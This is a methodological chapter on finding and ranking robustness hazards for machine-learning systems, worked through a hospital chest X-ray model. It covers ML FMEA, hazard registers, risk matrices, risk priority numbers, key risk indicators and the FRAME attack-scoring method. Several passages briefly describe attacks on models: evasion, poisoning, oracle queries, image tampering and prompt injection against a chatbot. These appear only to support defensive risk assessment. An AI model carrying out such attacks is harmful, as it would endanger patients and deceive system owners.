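In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take a component or step of work and ask how it could fail and what would follow. Process FMEA examines the steps of making a product. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving vehicle company Torc, apply process FMEA to machine learning. Their 2025 template divides development into eleven steps. In the first five, developers request, collect, ingest, validate and preprocess data. They then train, tune, analyse, deploy and validate the model, and finally analyse feedback from its use.

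For each step, the team names a failure mode and uses guide words to look for causes. It records the existing safeguards, the effect on the larger system, any recommended action and who is responsible for that action. The template also has columns for the three scores that make up a risk priority number, which is part of the ranking stage.

In the preprocessing step, for example, the failure mode is insufficient preprocessing. The word "missing" points to poor handling of missing values, and "incorrect" points to wrong scaling of the data. A hospital team could add "incorrect cropping" on the next line. The template also prompts for hazards that a team could easily miss in a HAZOP of the running system, such as data that were out of date by the time of training, or a test set too closely related to the training set. Schmitt and colleagues list updates to sensor firmware during development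 among the problems with incoming data. A hospital should also check whether its scanners' firmware has been updated, because an update could alter the images even if the scanners are the same.

The template comes with causes and safeguards already filled in, which saves time, but some of the safeguards do not match their causes. For an unsuitable learning algorithm, the listed safeguard is an automated search for better training settings, which could leave the unsuitable algorithm in place. For badly designed input features, the safeguard is documenting changes to the data, which would help somebody trace the problem but would not prevent it. A team can reuse the causes but should check whether each safeguard would work.

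The method tends to miss harm that occurs even when every step goes well. If the hospital builds an excellent model and radiologists start skimming the X-rays it doesn't flag, none of the eleven steps has failed. The 2025 version also starts with requests for data, after the developers have chosen the problem. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, and a step for producing the correct answers or reward signals that the model learns from. Teams that still use the older template should include both steps.

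### Ready-made lists of hazards and attacks

The easiest way to search for hazards is to use an existing list. Besides the 24-item Siemens list, teams can use the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), which is available on the European Defence Agency's website. It lists hazards by life-cycle phase and gives the possible damage, relevant metrics and countermeasures for each.

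A team should go through such a list and ask what each entry would look like in its own system. One TAID entry covers data that represent the real world badly, such as data from a different climate, from night instead of day, or from a sensor with a different position or resolution. For the hospital, an example would be images from another maker's X-ray scanner.

Lists are especially useful for attacks, because clinicians and data scientists may have no experience of them. The TAID Working Group distinguishes evasion attacks, which use altered inputs to fool a finished model, from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the model or its data during training. In an oracle attack, an attacker queries the model repeatedly to learn about its design or training data. Tampering with an X-ray before it reaches the hospital's model would be an evasion attack. The list should also prompt the hospital to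 ask who could have altered the training images.

A general list cannot include hazards specific to one system, such as the hospital's cropping program. It can also lead a team to think it has finished once it has ticked every box. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, warn that abstract descriptions of risk leave each assessor to interpret them, so assessments may be incomplete and inconsistent. One assessor may take "insufficient robustness" to mean noise while a colleague thinks of hackers, and both may tick the same box.

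### Checking the search against incidents

Before the workshops at the warfarin clinic, staff and researchers had investigated critical incidents, interviewed people and held regular board meetings about safety. Potts and colleagues compared the workshop results with this earlier work and found large gaps. The incident investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples.

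This was partly because the map covered only the work the clinic controlled. Both groups followed the map closely, so they paid little attention to what happened when patients moved between services, where the earlier work had found the most serious risks.

To check the register, someone takes each recorded incident, complaint and near miss and looks for the entry that covers it. If there isn't one, the team adds it and asks why the search missed that hazard. The hospital could use its records of rejected and repeated X-rays, reports of software faults, and cases where a radiologist found a collapsed lung that the model had not flagged.

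Incident records have the opposite weakness to workshops, since they contain only failures that have already happened and that somebody noticed. They don't cover problems with a scanner the hospital has not installed. For a new system, the team has to use records from similar products or other hospitals, and monitoring after release will add more cases.

### Merging duplicates and recording exclusions

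Several searches will produce overlapping entries, and deciding which ones match takes judgement. When two of the researchers in the warfarin study independently compared the lists, their agreement was only moderate (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then added a category for partial matches, such as when one group had listed being unaware that a patient needed transport and the other had listed failing to identify special requirements of any kind.

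A sensible rule is to merge two entries only if they have the same cause, affect the same component and lead to the same harm. The merged entry should keep both sources. If one entry is broader than the other, the team should keep the specific one and link it to the broader one. If a single entry for "poor image quality" replaced separate entries for motion blur, wrong cropping and a dirty detector, the team could not tell from it which images to collect for a test.

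A team also should not merge entries just because they share a title. The TAID list has two entries called "Inadequate Composition of test and training data". One is about test data that resemble the training data too closely, and the other, despite its title, is about poor labelling. Deleting one as a duplicate would lose a hazard.

A written record should also list each excluded hazard, the reason for leaving it out, who decided and what would reopen the question. The hospital might exclude X-rays of children because its operating conditions cover only adults, and reconsider if the children's ward asks to use the model. Low likelihood is not a good reason to exclude a hazard at this stage because, as in the power-grid case, it doesn't account for how severe the harm would be.

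Without such a record, important issues can be lost, as happened at the warfarin clinic. The failure-mode group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The subject did not fit the structure of the exercise, so the group "parked" it, and it never reached the final results. Potts and colleagues recommend writing down issues that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly in case the scope needs to change.

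### What each entry should contain

Each entry needs a source and an owner, in addition to the cause, the affected component and the possible harm. The source shows how the team found the hazard, so that others can check the evidence. The owner is a named person or role that keeps the entry up to date and answers questions about it.

Hazard A in the hospital's register is a useful entry: "Images from the new vendor's scanner differ in contrast from the training images, so the model may score collapsed lungs below the cut-off and leave urgent X-rays in the ordinary queue." From this, the hospital can estimate how many patients will be imaged on the scanner, and a tester knows which images to ask for. An entry such as "The model may not be robust" is useless because it is true of every model and doesn't identify what might change, who might get hurt or what to test.

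The hospital registers four hazards:

| Hazard | Cause | Affected component | Possible harm | Source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. New scanner vendor** | The hospital buys scanners whose images differ in contrast | Model and cut-off score | Missed collapsed lungs wait in the queue and treatment starts late | Purchasing plan, TAID list | Head of radiology |
| **B. Motion blur** | Patients move or breathe during the exposure | Image from the scanner | Blur hides the thin edge of the lung, and treatment starts late | HAZOP ("less" sharpness), records of repeated X-rays | Lead radiographer |
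| **C. Wrong cropping by software** | The cropping program cuts off part of a lung | Preprocessing | The trapped air is outside the image the model receives, and treatment starts late | HAZOP ("part of" image), FMEA of preprocessing | Imaging software manager |
| **D. Deliberate tampering** | Someone with access alters an image before it reaches the model | Archive and network | The model misses a real collapsed lung or flags a false one ahead of urgent cases | TAID list | Security officer |

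The register does not yet contain scores. It lists the hazards by letter, and the hospital has not decided whether Hazard A matters more than tampering.

It also helps to record the harm from both false negatives and false positives where both can happen. The new scanner could raise the model's scores instead of lowering them, and many false alarms would delay care for other patients. If the hospital registers only missed cases, it may later test only for those.

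### General-purpose models

The hospital's model does one task, so one register can cover it. A general-purpose model might draft radiology reports and answer patients' questions, and the same error could be trivial in one use and dangerous in another. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, argue that the use should determine which risks are relevant. For instance, invented facts are a serious problem when a model summarises search results but perhaps not when it helps someone brainstorm a story.

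The researchers, who work at IBM, connect risks to six parts of a system. The *use case* is the broad domain, such as hiring, and the *use* is the specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The *context* includes who will use the output and where it will go. The other parts are the training data, the model and the prompt, which is the input the model receives, including any standing instructions. An organisation that applies the same model to a new problem can reuse what it knows about the model's risks but has to examine the new use and context.

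To show how this could work, Piorkowski and colleagues took five risks from an IBM catalogue and asked five AI risk researchers when each one might apply. The panel identified fourteen conditions, which the team turned into three questionnaires. Someone who knows the problem, such as a product owner, answers the first while defining the use. Data scientists answer the second when the organisation acquires a model and the third when it adapts the model to the use.

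Their example is a chatbot that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. Visitors can type anything and see the reply, and some may be malicious. These conditions create a potential risk of prompt injection, in which a user's text makes the model behave in ways its developers did not intend. A data scientist also checks whether the model's maker screened the training data for toxic content. If the documentation doesn't mention screening and no benchmark results exist, the researchers would flag toxic output as a potential risk, because there is no evidence against it. A reviewer then decides which flagged risks are relevant.

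That treatment of missing information is probably the most useful part for robustness. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that a company that builds on someone else's model may have no access to details of how it was trained. The company then can't tell whether its own inputs would be unfamiliar to the model, and it should record that uncertainty in the register and name an owner for it. The context questions are also easy to adapt. Tan and colleagues note that developers should evaluate a chatbot on misspellings, varied grammar and different dialects, so the product owner could say which languages and dialects visitors speak.

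The IBM work presents a design and a worked example but does not measure how many risks the questionnaires would catch or miss. It also leaves out wider effects that do not belong to any part of the system, such as effects on jobs. An organisation can keep the problem manageable by registering hazards separately for each approved use and requiring a new hazard search before anyone adds another use.

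### Signs of a narrow search, and the limits of any search

The columns of a register can show that the team searched too narrowly. If almost every entry lists "model" as the affected component, the team has probably neglected the scanners, the other software and the people. If every entry has the same source, the team has used only one method. Parts of the system map with no entries need a second check. So does an empty list of exclusions, because a team that has considered many hazards will usually have rejected some. A recent incident that no entry covers is the strongest sign of a narrow search.

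By these standards, the hospital's four-entry register is far too short for real use. It has no entries for bedridden patients, whom staff X-ray lying down, for a change in how the archive compresses images, or for radiologists who rely too much on the flags.

Even a thorough team cannot prove that it has found everything, because it would need a complete list to compare its own with. It can get a rough idea of what is missing with a technique that biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. If few do, the lake must hold many more fish than they have caught. With $n_1$ hazards from one search, $n_2$ from another and $m$ in common, one version of the estimate is

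$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1.$$

Potts and colleagues applied this to the warfarin clinic. The two groups listed 61 and 72 risks, with about 23 in common when partial matches are counted as half, which gives an estimated total of roughly 190. Together the groups had found about 110 different risks, so some 80 would still be missing.

The estimate is unreliable because it depends on the two searches being independent. Two groups with the same map are likely to notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Hazards are also harder to count than fish, since one group may split a problem that the other lists as a single item. A small overlap is still good evidence that hazards are missing, but two groups may have a large overlap only because they think alike.

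The number of possible hazards also depends on where people use the system. Tan and colleagues compare a cleaning robot in an apartment with one in a park, where the robot has to cope with weather, seasons and uneven ground. A hospital is more controlled than a park, but its equipment, staff and patients still change, and any of these changes can make a register incomplete.

A more realistic goal is to show that the team has used all the sources it reasonably could. Dong and colleagues' template for a safety argument similarly defines completeness as covering every source of safety requirements, such as hazard analyses, standards and legislation. This is a weaker claim than having found every hazard, but other people can check it. It also sets a higher standard than accepting the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a problem. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) points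 out that calling a consequence "unintended" shows only that the developers did not anticipate it, and that in many cases they could have prevented it if they had.

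## Ranking the risks

The hospital's register lists four hazards in no particular order: scanners from a new vendor (A), motion blur (B), wrong cropping (C) and deliberate tampering (D). To rank them, the hospital has to estimate how often each condition will occur and how much harm it will do. Teams usually rank hazards with a risk matrix, a risk priority number or an expected loss. These methods need different amounts of information and can rank the same hazards differently.

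### Three ways to score a risk

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. Someone decides in advance what level of risk each cell stands for, usually marking it with a traffic-light colour, so the team only has to choose a row and column for each hazard. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) assign immediate action to red, a control process to orange, monitoring to yellow and only the usual controls to green.

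Risk matrices are quick to use and easy to understand. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticizes them but notes that people recommend them especially when there is little or no data.

A risk priority number (RPN) also takes account of how hard a failure is to detect:

$$\text{RPN}=S\times O\times D,$$

where $S$ is severity, $O$ is occurrence and $D$ is difficulty of detection. Each usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high $D$ means that existing checks would probably miss the problem. The machine learning template by Schmitt and colleagues keeps these columns unchanged from standard practice. They argue that safety reviewers already know the format and can quickly find the high-risk entries.

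Expected loss uses real quantities in place of scores. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and does harm $h_i$, then

$$\text{expected loss}=\sum_i p_i h_i.$$

Its main advantage is that the result has a unit, such as deaths or euros, so a team can add up several risks or compare a risk with the cost of reducing it. The difficulty is finding the probabilities and agreeing on a unit for the harm.

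The hospital can simplify the formula because all four hazards threaten the same harm, a collapsed lung that the model fails to flag. It only has to count cases. If a condition affects a share $s$ of images and lowers the model's sensitivity by $d$, the hospital's 1,000 collapsed lungs a year give

$$\text{extra missed cases}=1{,}000\times s\times d.$$

For the new scanner, 10% of images and a drop of 10 percentage points give $1{,}000\times0.10\times0.10=10$ extra missed cases a year. The hospital also scores each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity, occurrence and detection:

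| Hazard | Share of images | Guessed drop in sensitivity | Extra missed cases a year | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. New scanner vendor** | 10% | 10 points | 10 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| **B. Motion blur** | 20% | 3 points | 6 | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 |
| **C. Wrong cropping** | 0.5% | 40 points | 2 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 |
| **D. Deliberate tampering** | 0.01% | 90 points | 0.09 | 4 × 1 × 5 = 20 |

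Severity is 4 throughout because each hazard leads to a late diagnosis. Occurrence depends on the share of images affected. Detection is 1 for wrong cropping because anyone looking at the cropped image can see that part of a lung is missing. It is 5 for tampering because a skilled attacker leaves no visible trace. The drops in sensitivity are guesses, which the hospital can correct only by testing.

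### Why cropping and tampering change places

Both calculations rank the new scanner first and motion blur second, but they rank the other two risks in opposite order. Wrong cropping causes about 22 times as many missed cases as tampering, yet tampering's risk priority number is two and a half times as high.

Much of the disagreement comes from the occurrence scores. Wrong cropping affects 50 times as many images as tampering, but its score is only twice as high. Tampering scores 1, the lowest possible score, and would still score 1 if it were a thousand times rarer.

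Detection has the opposite effect, increasing tampering's number fivefold relative to cropping's, but it isn't included in the count of missed cases. The drop in sensitivity affects only the count. The drop is larger for tampering (90 points against 40), but not by nearly enough to offset the difference in frequency.

Detection matters because a missed case does less harm if somebody catches it in time. The hospital can include this in the expected loss by multiplying each count by $1-c$, where $c$ is the share of missed cases that staff catch before the delay matters. If staff never catch the cases missed because of tampering, they would have to catch more than 95.5% of those missed because of cropping before tampering became the larger risk. The hospital can discuss whether that is realistic much more easily than whether tampering is "five times" as difficult to detect as cropping. Giving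 cropping a detection score of 1 also assumes that somebody looks at the cropped images, which may not happen if the images go only to the model.

The expected-loss formula assumes that collapsed lungs are as common in the affected images as in all the others. That may be roughly true for a new scanner, but it may not be for tampering, because attackers can choose their targets. Altering 0.01% of images means altering two a year. If an attacker picks two patients with collapsed lungs, the expected number of extra missed cases is $2\times0.9=1.8$, almost the same as for wrong cropping.

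A plain matrix of likelihood and severity would cause a different problem, because no sensible version could rank motion blur below the new scanner. Blur occurs more often and is equally severe, but it causes fewer missed cases. The hospital could avoid this by scoring how often each condition makes the model fail instead of how often the condition occurs.

### The case against multiplying scores

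Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they show an order but not the distances between steps. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. An article in Quality Digest on risk priority numbers makes a similar point about temperatures. A 60-degree day is not three-quarters as hot as an 80-degree day, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Multiplying ordinal scores is even harder to justify, because they contain less information than temperatures.

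The hospital can see the effect by numbering its five occurrence levels 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40 instead of 1 to 5. The order of the levels and the facts about the hospital stay the same, but the risk priority numbers become 480 for A, 320 for B, 40 for C and 20 for D, which puts cropping ahead of tampering. The original order of C and D therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of labels. Renumbering is an easy way to check any ranking of this kind, and a team should distrust the positions that change.

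*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* describes the method as well documented and easy to apply but seriously flawed. It criticises the misuse of ordinal numbers, the gaps in the scale and the many duplicate values. On the hospital's scales, 125 combinations of scores produce only 30 different numbers, with nothing between 100 and 125. A team that treats the result as a continuous measure of risk may read meaning into differences that come only from the arithmetic.

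Risk matrices avoid explicit multiplication but have related problems. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk. A review of oil-industry papers in JPT also lists centring bias, the tendency of raters to avoid the ends of a scale.

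Cox's most serious result is that a risk matrix can rank hazards worse than chance when the more severe hazards are rarer. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A simple matrix divides each scale at 0.5. It rates a hazard as medium if one value is high and the other low, and as low if both are low. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium, although its risk (severity times frequency) is only 0.035. Another with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, although its risk is 0.14. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125, and every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly on average.

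Robustness hazards could easily follow this pattern. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that people work hardest to prevent the worst events, which makes those events rarer. In the hospital's table, too, the two rarest conditions have the largest drops in sensitivity.

It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (-0.81). Even so, the matrix correctly placed the medium risks above the low ones. However, the calculated risks within the "low" category varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3.

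The researchers produced the reversal that Cox described only by adding artificial hazards, based on a curve fitted to the real data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with an observed risk of 3 was rated low. The error can therefore happen with plausible numbers, but the study doesn't show that it is common. The researchers also assigned the severities themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for the worst, so the "true" risks partly reflect their judgement.

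### The car industry's replacement

Carmakers and their suppliers have used risk priority numbers heavily, but their trade bodies have now abandoned them. A manual from AIAG (2008), the American industry group, had already suggested that the number should not be the main way to assess risk. In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with "action priority". VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists this among the main changes. According to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, companies that accept the handbook include GM, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen.

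An article in Quality Digest (2020) illustrates the problem that the change addresses with two failures. One scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the other scores 3, 8 and 10, so both have a risk priority number of 240. The first could kill a customer if it gets past the checks, while the second will annoy many customers. The older method partly dealt with this through a separate rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its risk priority number.

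Action priority uses a lookup table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores (Gray, 2019, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*). Severity has the most influence, followed by occurrence and then detection.

The Quality Digest article applies the table to a drill press that puts holes in the wrong place when a worker positions a part badly. The scores are 7, 8 and 8, and the action priority is high. Adding an electrical contact that stops the drill when the part is out of position lowers the detection score to 2. The risk priority number would fall from 448 to 112, but the action priority stays high, even though the faulty parts have disappeared. It becomes low only after another change makes bad positioning rare.

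This preference for prevention makes sense in a factory, where workers would otherwise have to keep correcting the part, but it suits machine learning less well. A hospital cannot stop patients from moving, so rejecting blurred X-rays automatically may be its best option, and the action priority might understate how much this helps.

The hospital also cannot look up its own scores in the car industry's table. In the handbook, an occurrence of 1 means that a failure cannot physically happen, so the table gives such a failure low priority even if it would be potentially fatal and impossible to detect. The hospital gave tampering an occurrence of 1 because it is rare. A team that uses the table also needs to use the handbook's definitions of the scores.

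Action priority avoids the misleading arithmetic, but people still had to judge which priority each combination should get. It also has only three levels, so a team with twenty high-priority risks needs another way to decide which to test first.

### When rough scores are good enough

These objections are not decisive, because most teams lack reliable probabilities to use instead, especially before testing. Julian Talbot (2018) acknowledges Cox's criticisms but defends matrices as an effective way to get timely results in a facilitated workshop. The hospital could score four hazards in an hour, while a good estimate of how often patients move during an X-ray might take weeks.

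Scores also make disagreements visible. If the head of radiology gives wrong cropping a detection score of 1 and the software manager gives it a 4, they probably have different ideas about who checks the images. That is worth finding out even if the scores are crude. For this to work, the team has to write down what each score means and why it was given, because a coloured cell alone doesn't show the judgement behind it.

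Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them, which seems right. In the X-ray example, rough scores are enough to separate the new scanner from hazards that hardly matter. The team should estimate frequencies and losses directly when two hazards are close, when a severe harm is very rare, or when renumbering changes the order. An uncertain estimate of the number of missed cases is usually more useful than an exact product of scores, because someone can later check it against the hospital's records.

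### Key risk indicators

The hospital's expected losses so far depend on guessed drops in sensitivity. In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), from the company Neurocat and Volkswagen, proposed an early method for calculating such losses from a model's measured behaviour. They start from statistical decision theory, which defines the risk of a decision rule $d$ as its average loss over the inputs $x$ it will meet:

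$$R(d)=\int L(d(x))\,dP(x).$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of inputs, and the loss $L$ is a number for how much damage a decision does. To include robustness, they replace the decision rule with a model $f$ and add a random perturbation $\delta$ to each input. The distribution of perturbations, $P_x$, may depend on the input. Averaging over both gives

$$\rho=\int\!\!\int L(f(x+\delta))\,dP_x(\delta)\,dP(x).$$

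The inner integral averages the loss over all the changes that might happen to one image, and the outer integral averages the result over all images. By contrast, the distance to the nearest error does not account for how likely the change causing that error is, or how much the error matters. Another common measure of robustness against attacks uses the worst allowed change to each image, as if an attacker always found it. Schwerdtner and colleagues argue that a very damaging change that almost never happens should get less attention than a milder one that happens regularly.

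Nobody can solve the integrals exactly, because there is no formula for the distribution of real X-rays. The researchers estimate them by the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing random samples and averaging the results:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{a=1}^{N}\sum_{b=1}^{M}L(f(x_a+\delta_b)).$$

With $N=500$ X-rays and $M=20$ random amounts of blur, for example, the hospital would run the model 10,000 times and take the average loss.

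It would be wasteful to sample all conditions together. A random set of 10,000 images would contain about one case of tampering. The method therefore estimates the risk $\hat\rho_i$ separately for each scenario and combines the results with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\hat\rho=\sum_i\alpha_i\hat\rho_i.$$

Each $\hat\rho_i$ is a key risk indicator. The team can test as many altered images as it needs and then give them an appropriately small weight. It can also add a scenario later, or change the weights when conditions change, without rerunning all the earlier tests.

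The hospital's count of missed cases is a simple version of this sum. Let the loss be 1 for a missed collapsed lung and 0 for one the model flags, and suppose that no image has more than one of the four problems. The miss rate is 6% under ordinary conditions, so the guessed drops make it 16% for A, 9% for B, 46% for C and 96% for D. Weighting these by the shares of images gives

$$0.6949(0.06)+0.10(0.16)+0.20(0.09)+0.005(0.46)+0.0001(0.96)\approx0.0781.$$

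That is about 78 missed cases a year, 18 more than the 60 the hospital would expect under ordinary conditions. The 18 extra cases are the sum of the four figures in the hospital's table. The weights are essential because without them, tampering would rank first and motion blur last.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The classifiers had 72 or 114 layers, and the training for some included noisy images or simulated attacks. The researchers tested them on changes in brightness and contrast, shadows, rotation, three kinds of random noise, artificial rain and fog, and three kinds of attack.

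Separate indicators showed which training methods helped with which problems. Adding noise and ordinary image edits to the training data improved resistance to random noise about as much as resistance to attacks. A different training objective greatly improved resistance to attacks but hardly affected anything else. A single overall score might not have revealed that this second method would do little for a team worried about fog.

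The study demonstrates the calculation but is a poor example of risk assessment. Its loss measured only whether the predicted category changed, so confusing a cat with a dog counted as much as confusing a cat with a truck. The final score was an unweighted average of all the indicators, although the method is meant to weight scenarios by likelihood. In the hospital, an unweighted average of the ordinary condition and the four hazards would give a miss rate of about 35% instead of 7.8%.

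Schwerdtner and colleagues left the hardest parts, realistic losses and data distributions, to later work. In their example of a self-driving car, missing a pedestrian on the road is worse than missing one where the car cannot drive, so counting wrong pixels would not measure the danger. Someone who knows the application has to decide how much worse it is.

### Ranking attacks with FRAME

A hospital can estimate the frequency of motion blur from its records, but it probably has no records of tampering. In *FRAME* (2025), Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University propose scoring attacks by how feasible they are and how well they have worked in published experiments. Someone who knows the system answers a questionnaire about it with a particular attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. The software then scores each attack on a fixed list:

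1. **Feasibility.** Each condition the attack needs, such as access to the training data, has a score from 0 to 1. FRAME multiplies these scores, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.
2. **Success rate.** FRAME looks up results for similar attacks on similar systems in a database of published research. If there is no exact match, it averages less similar cases and gives the closest ones more weight.
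3. **Likelihood.** For each version, the likelihood is feasibility times success rate. The combined likelihood is $L=1-(1-L_{\text{digital}})(1-L_{\text{physical}})$.
4. **Impact.** The owner rates the severity of each consequence from 0 to 1, and FRAME combines the ratings into an impact $I$.
5. **Final score.** The score is $10\times L\times I$, with a maximum of 10.

Suppose the conditions for a digital attack multiply to 0.1, and the product is 1 for the easiest attack on the list and 0.001 for the hardest. On a logarithmic scale, 0.1 is two-thirds of the way from the hardest attack to the easiest. If similar attacks succeeded 60% of the time, the digital likelihood is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times0.6=0.4$. With a physical likelihood of 0.1, the combined likelihood is $1-(1-0.4)\times(1-0.1)=0.46$.

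The impact formula has an error. The paper prints

$$I=\prod_i(1-s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the severity of consequence $i$, and then states that $I$ increases with the number and severity of the consequences. The printed formula does the opposite. In the example, a single consequence of severity 0.2 gives a final score of 3.68, and one of severity 0.8 gives only 0.92. An attack with the maximum severity of 1 would score zero.

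A formula that fits the description is

$$I=1-\prod_i(1-s_i).$$

It has the same form as the combined likelihood and gives the more severe attack the higher score of 3.68. But neither formula can produce a final score above 10, so the paper's upper limit would be unnecessary. The software may have used a different formula, such as a sum of severities. The preprint's August 2025 record lists only one version and no correction. Anyone planning to use FRAME should first check the impact calculation in the code.

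Rescaling feasibility also causes difficulty because the easiest attack always gets 1, even on a system where every attack is very hard, and the hardest gets 0, even if it is possible and would be disastrous. The scores can help order attacks on one system, but a 6 on one system does not necessarily mean more danger than a 4 on another. The hospital also cannot compare a FRAME score with its missed cases from motion blur.

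The success rates are uncertain too. A language model extracted them from published papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, so the rates may overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

Shapira and colleagues evaluated FRAME on six working systems from different fields, including an email malware detector, a satellite communication system and a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop. For the shop, the top risk, with a score of 5.984, was an attacker posing as a buyer and submitting many versions of a review to learn which ones the model would place near the top. An attack that slowed the system scored 2.849. The owners agreed with this order because manipulated reviews could mislead buyers, while delays would be noticed and fixed quickly.

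Three security experts, working together, rated FRAME's overall accuracy at an average of 9 out of 10 across the six systems. They rated its scores for individual top-five attacks 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance. These ratings are encouraging, but the experts and owners saw FRAME's answers before giving their opinions. A fairer test would have them rank the attacks on their own first and then compare the lists. The evaluation also did not test whether the high-ranked attacks worked on the six systems.

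FRAME can update its scores after the owner adds a defence, but the update probably exaggerates the benefit. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against the defended system. In the paper's example, a score of 6 and a new success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes the attack's success rate before the defence. If that rate was 60%, the defence has halved it, so the score should fall only to 3.

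A more recent paper, *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026), uses Monte Carlo simulation to turn ranges of attack likelihood and impact into a distribution of possible losses. A distribution would suit tampering better than a single average. An expected 0.09 missed cases a year could mean a rare attack on one patient or an even rarer one on dozens at once, and a hospital might prepare for those differently.

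### What the ranked list should contain

The ranked list gives each risk a position, a score with its uncertainty, the source of every number and a decision. It orders whole risks, not the individual images in a test, which testers may order later for other reasons. The source matters because a frequency from a year of records deserves more trust than one suggested in a meeting. If a number is a guess, the entry should say who made it and what they based it on.

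The decision is one of four:

- **Test** when the risk could be serious and a result would change what the team does.
- **Treat** when the team already knows enough to act, particularly if the remedy is cheap.
- **Monitor** when the risk is low for now but could grow, or when useful data will only come from real use.
- **Accept** when somebody with the authority to do so judges the remaining risk tolerable and records why.

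In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) note that machine learning researchers almost always try to lower risk by building more robust models. Organisations can also treat a risk by avoiding it, for instance by not using the model on certain images, or by transferring it, for instance through insurance. Insurance would cover some of the hospital's costs but wouldn't help a patient whose diagnosis came late.

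The hospital ranks its risks by extra missed cases and uses the risk priority numbers as a second check. To set its ranges, it asks the staff for the smallest and largest drops in sensitivity they would find believable. For tampering, the upper figure is based on an attacker who chooses patients with collapsed lungs.

| Rank | Risk | Extra missed cases a year (range) | Source of the numbers | Decision |
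|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **A. New scanner vendor** | 10 (5 to 20) | Share from the purchasing plan; drop guessed by the head of radiology | **Test** before the scanners go into use |
| 2 | **B. Motion blur** | 6 (2 to 20) | Share from records of repeated X-rays; drop guessed by the lead radiographer | **Test** |
| 3 | **C. Wrong cropping** | 2 (1 to 3) | Share from software fault reports; drop guessed by the software manager | **Treat** with an automatic check that both lungs are in the image |
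| 4 | **D. Deliberate tampering** | 0.09 (up to 1.8) | Share and drop guessed by the security officer | **Monitor** access to the image archive |

The ranges for A and B overlap so much that their order is provisional, so both are worth testing. Cropping ranks lower, but the hospital can deal with it immediately because the check is simple. A team therefore does not have to finish with the higher-ranked risks before starting on a lower one.

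Tampering stays on the list even though its expected loss is tiny, partly because its frequency is the least reliable number in the table. The security officer could improve the guess by considering an attacker's motive, goal, skill and equipment, as Breier and colleagues suggest. If the hospital learned of a similar attack elsewhere, or opened its archive to more outside users, it should score the risk again.

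Some mistakes are visible in the list itself. A cluster of scores just below the level that requires action suggests that people chose the scores to avoid the work. Identical ranges for every risk suggest that nobody considered the uncertainty of each risk separately. If every risk is marked "test", the team has not set priorities. If many are marked "accept" without a name beside them, nobody has taken responsibility for the harm that may follow.

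## Turning a ranked risk into a test specification

The hospital's ranked list puts the new scanner first and marks it "test", but a tester also needs to know which images to collect, what to measure and what result is good enough. The test specification provides this information by stating the condition, data, metric, sample size and acceptance criterion. Writing one is difficult because the list describes harm in ordinary words, such as late treatment, and testers can only count the model's outputs.

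### From a hazard to a number

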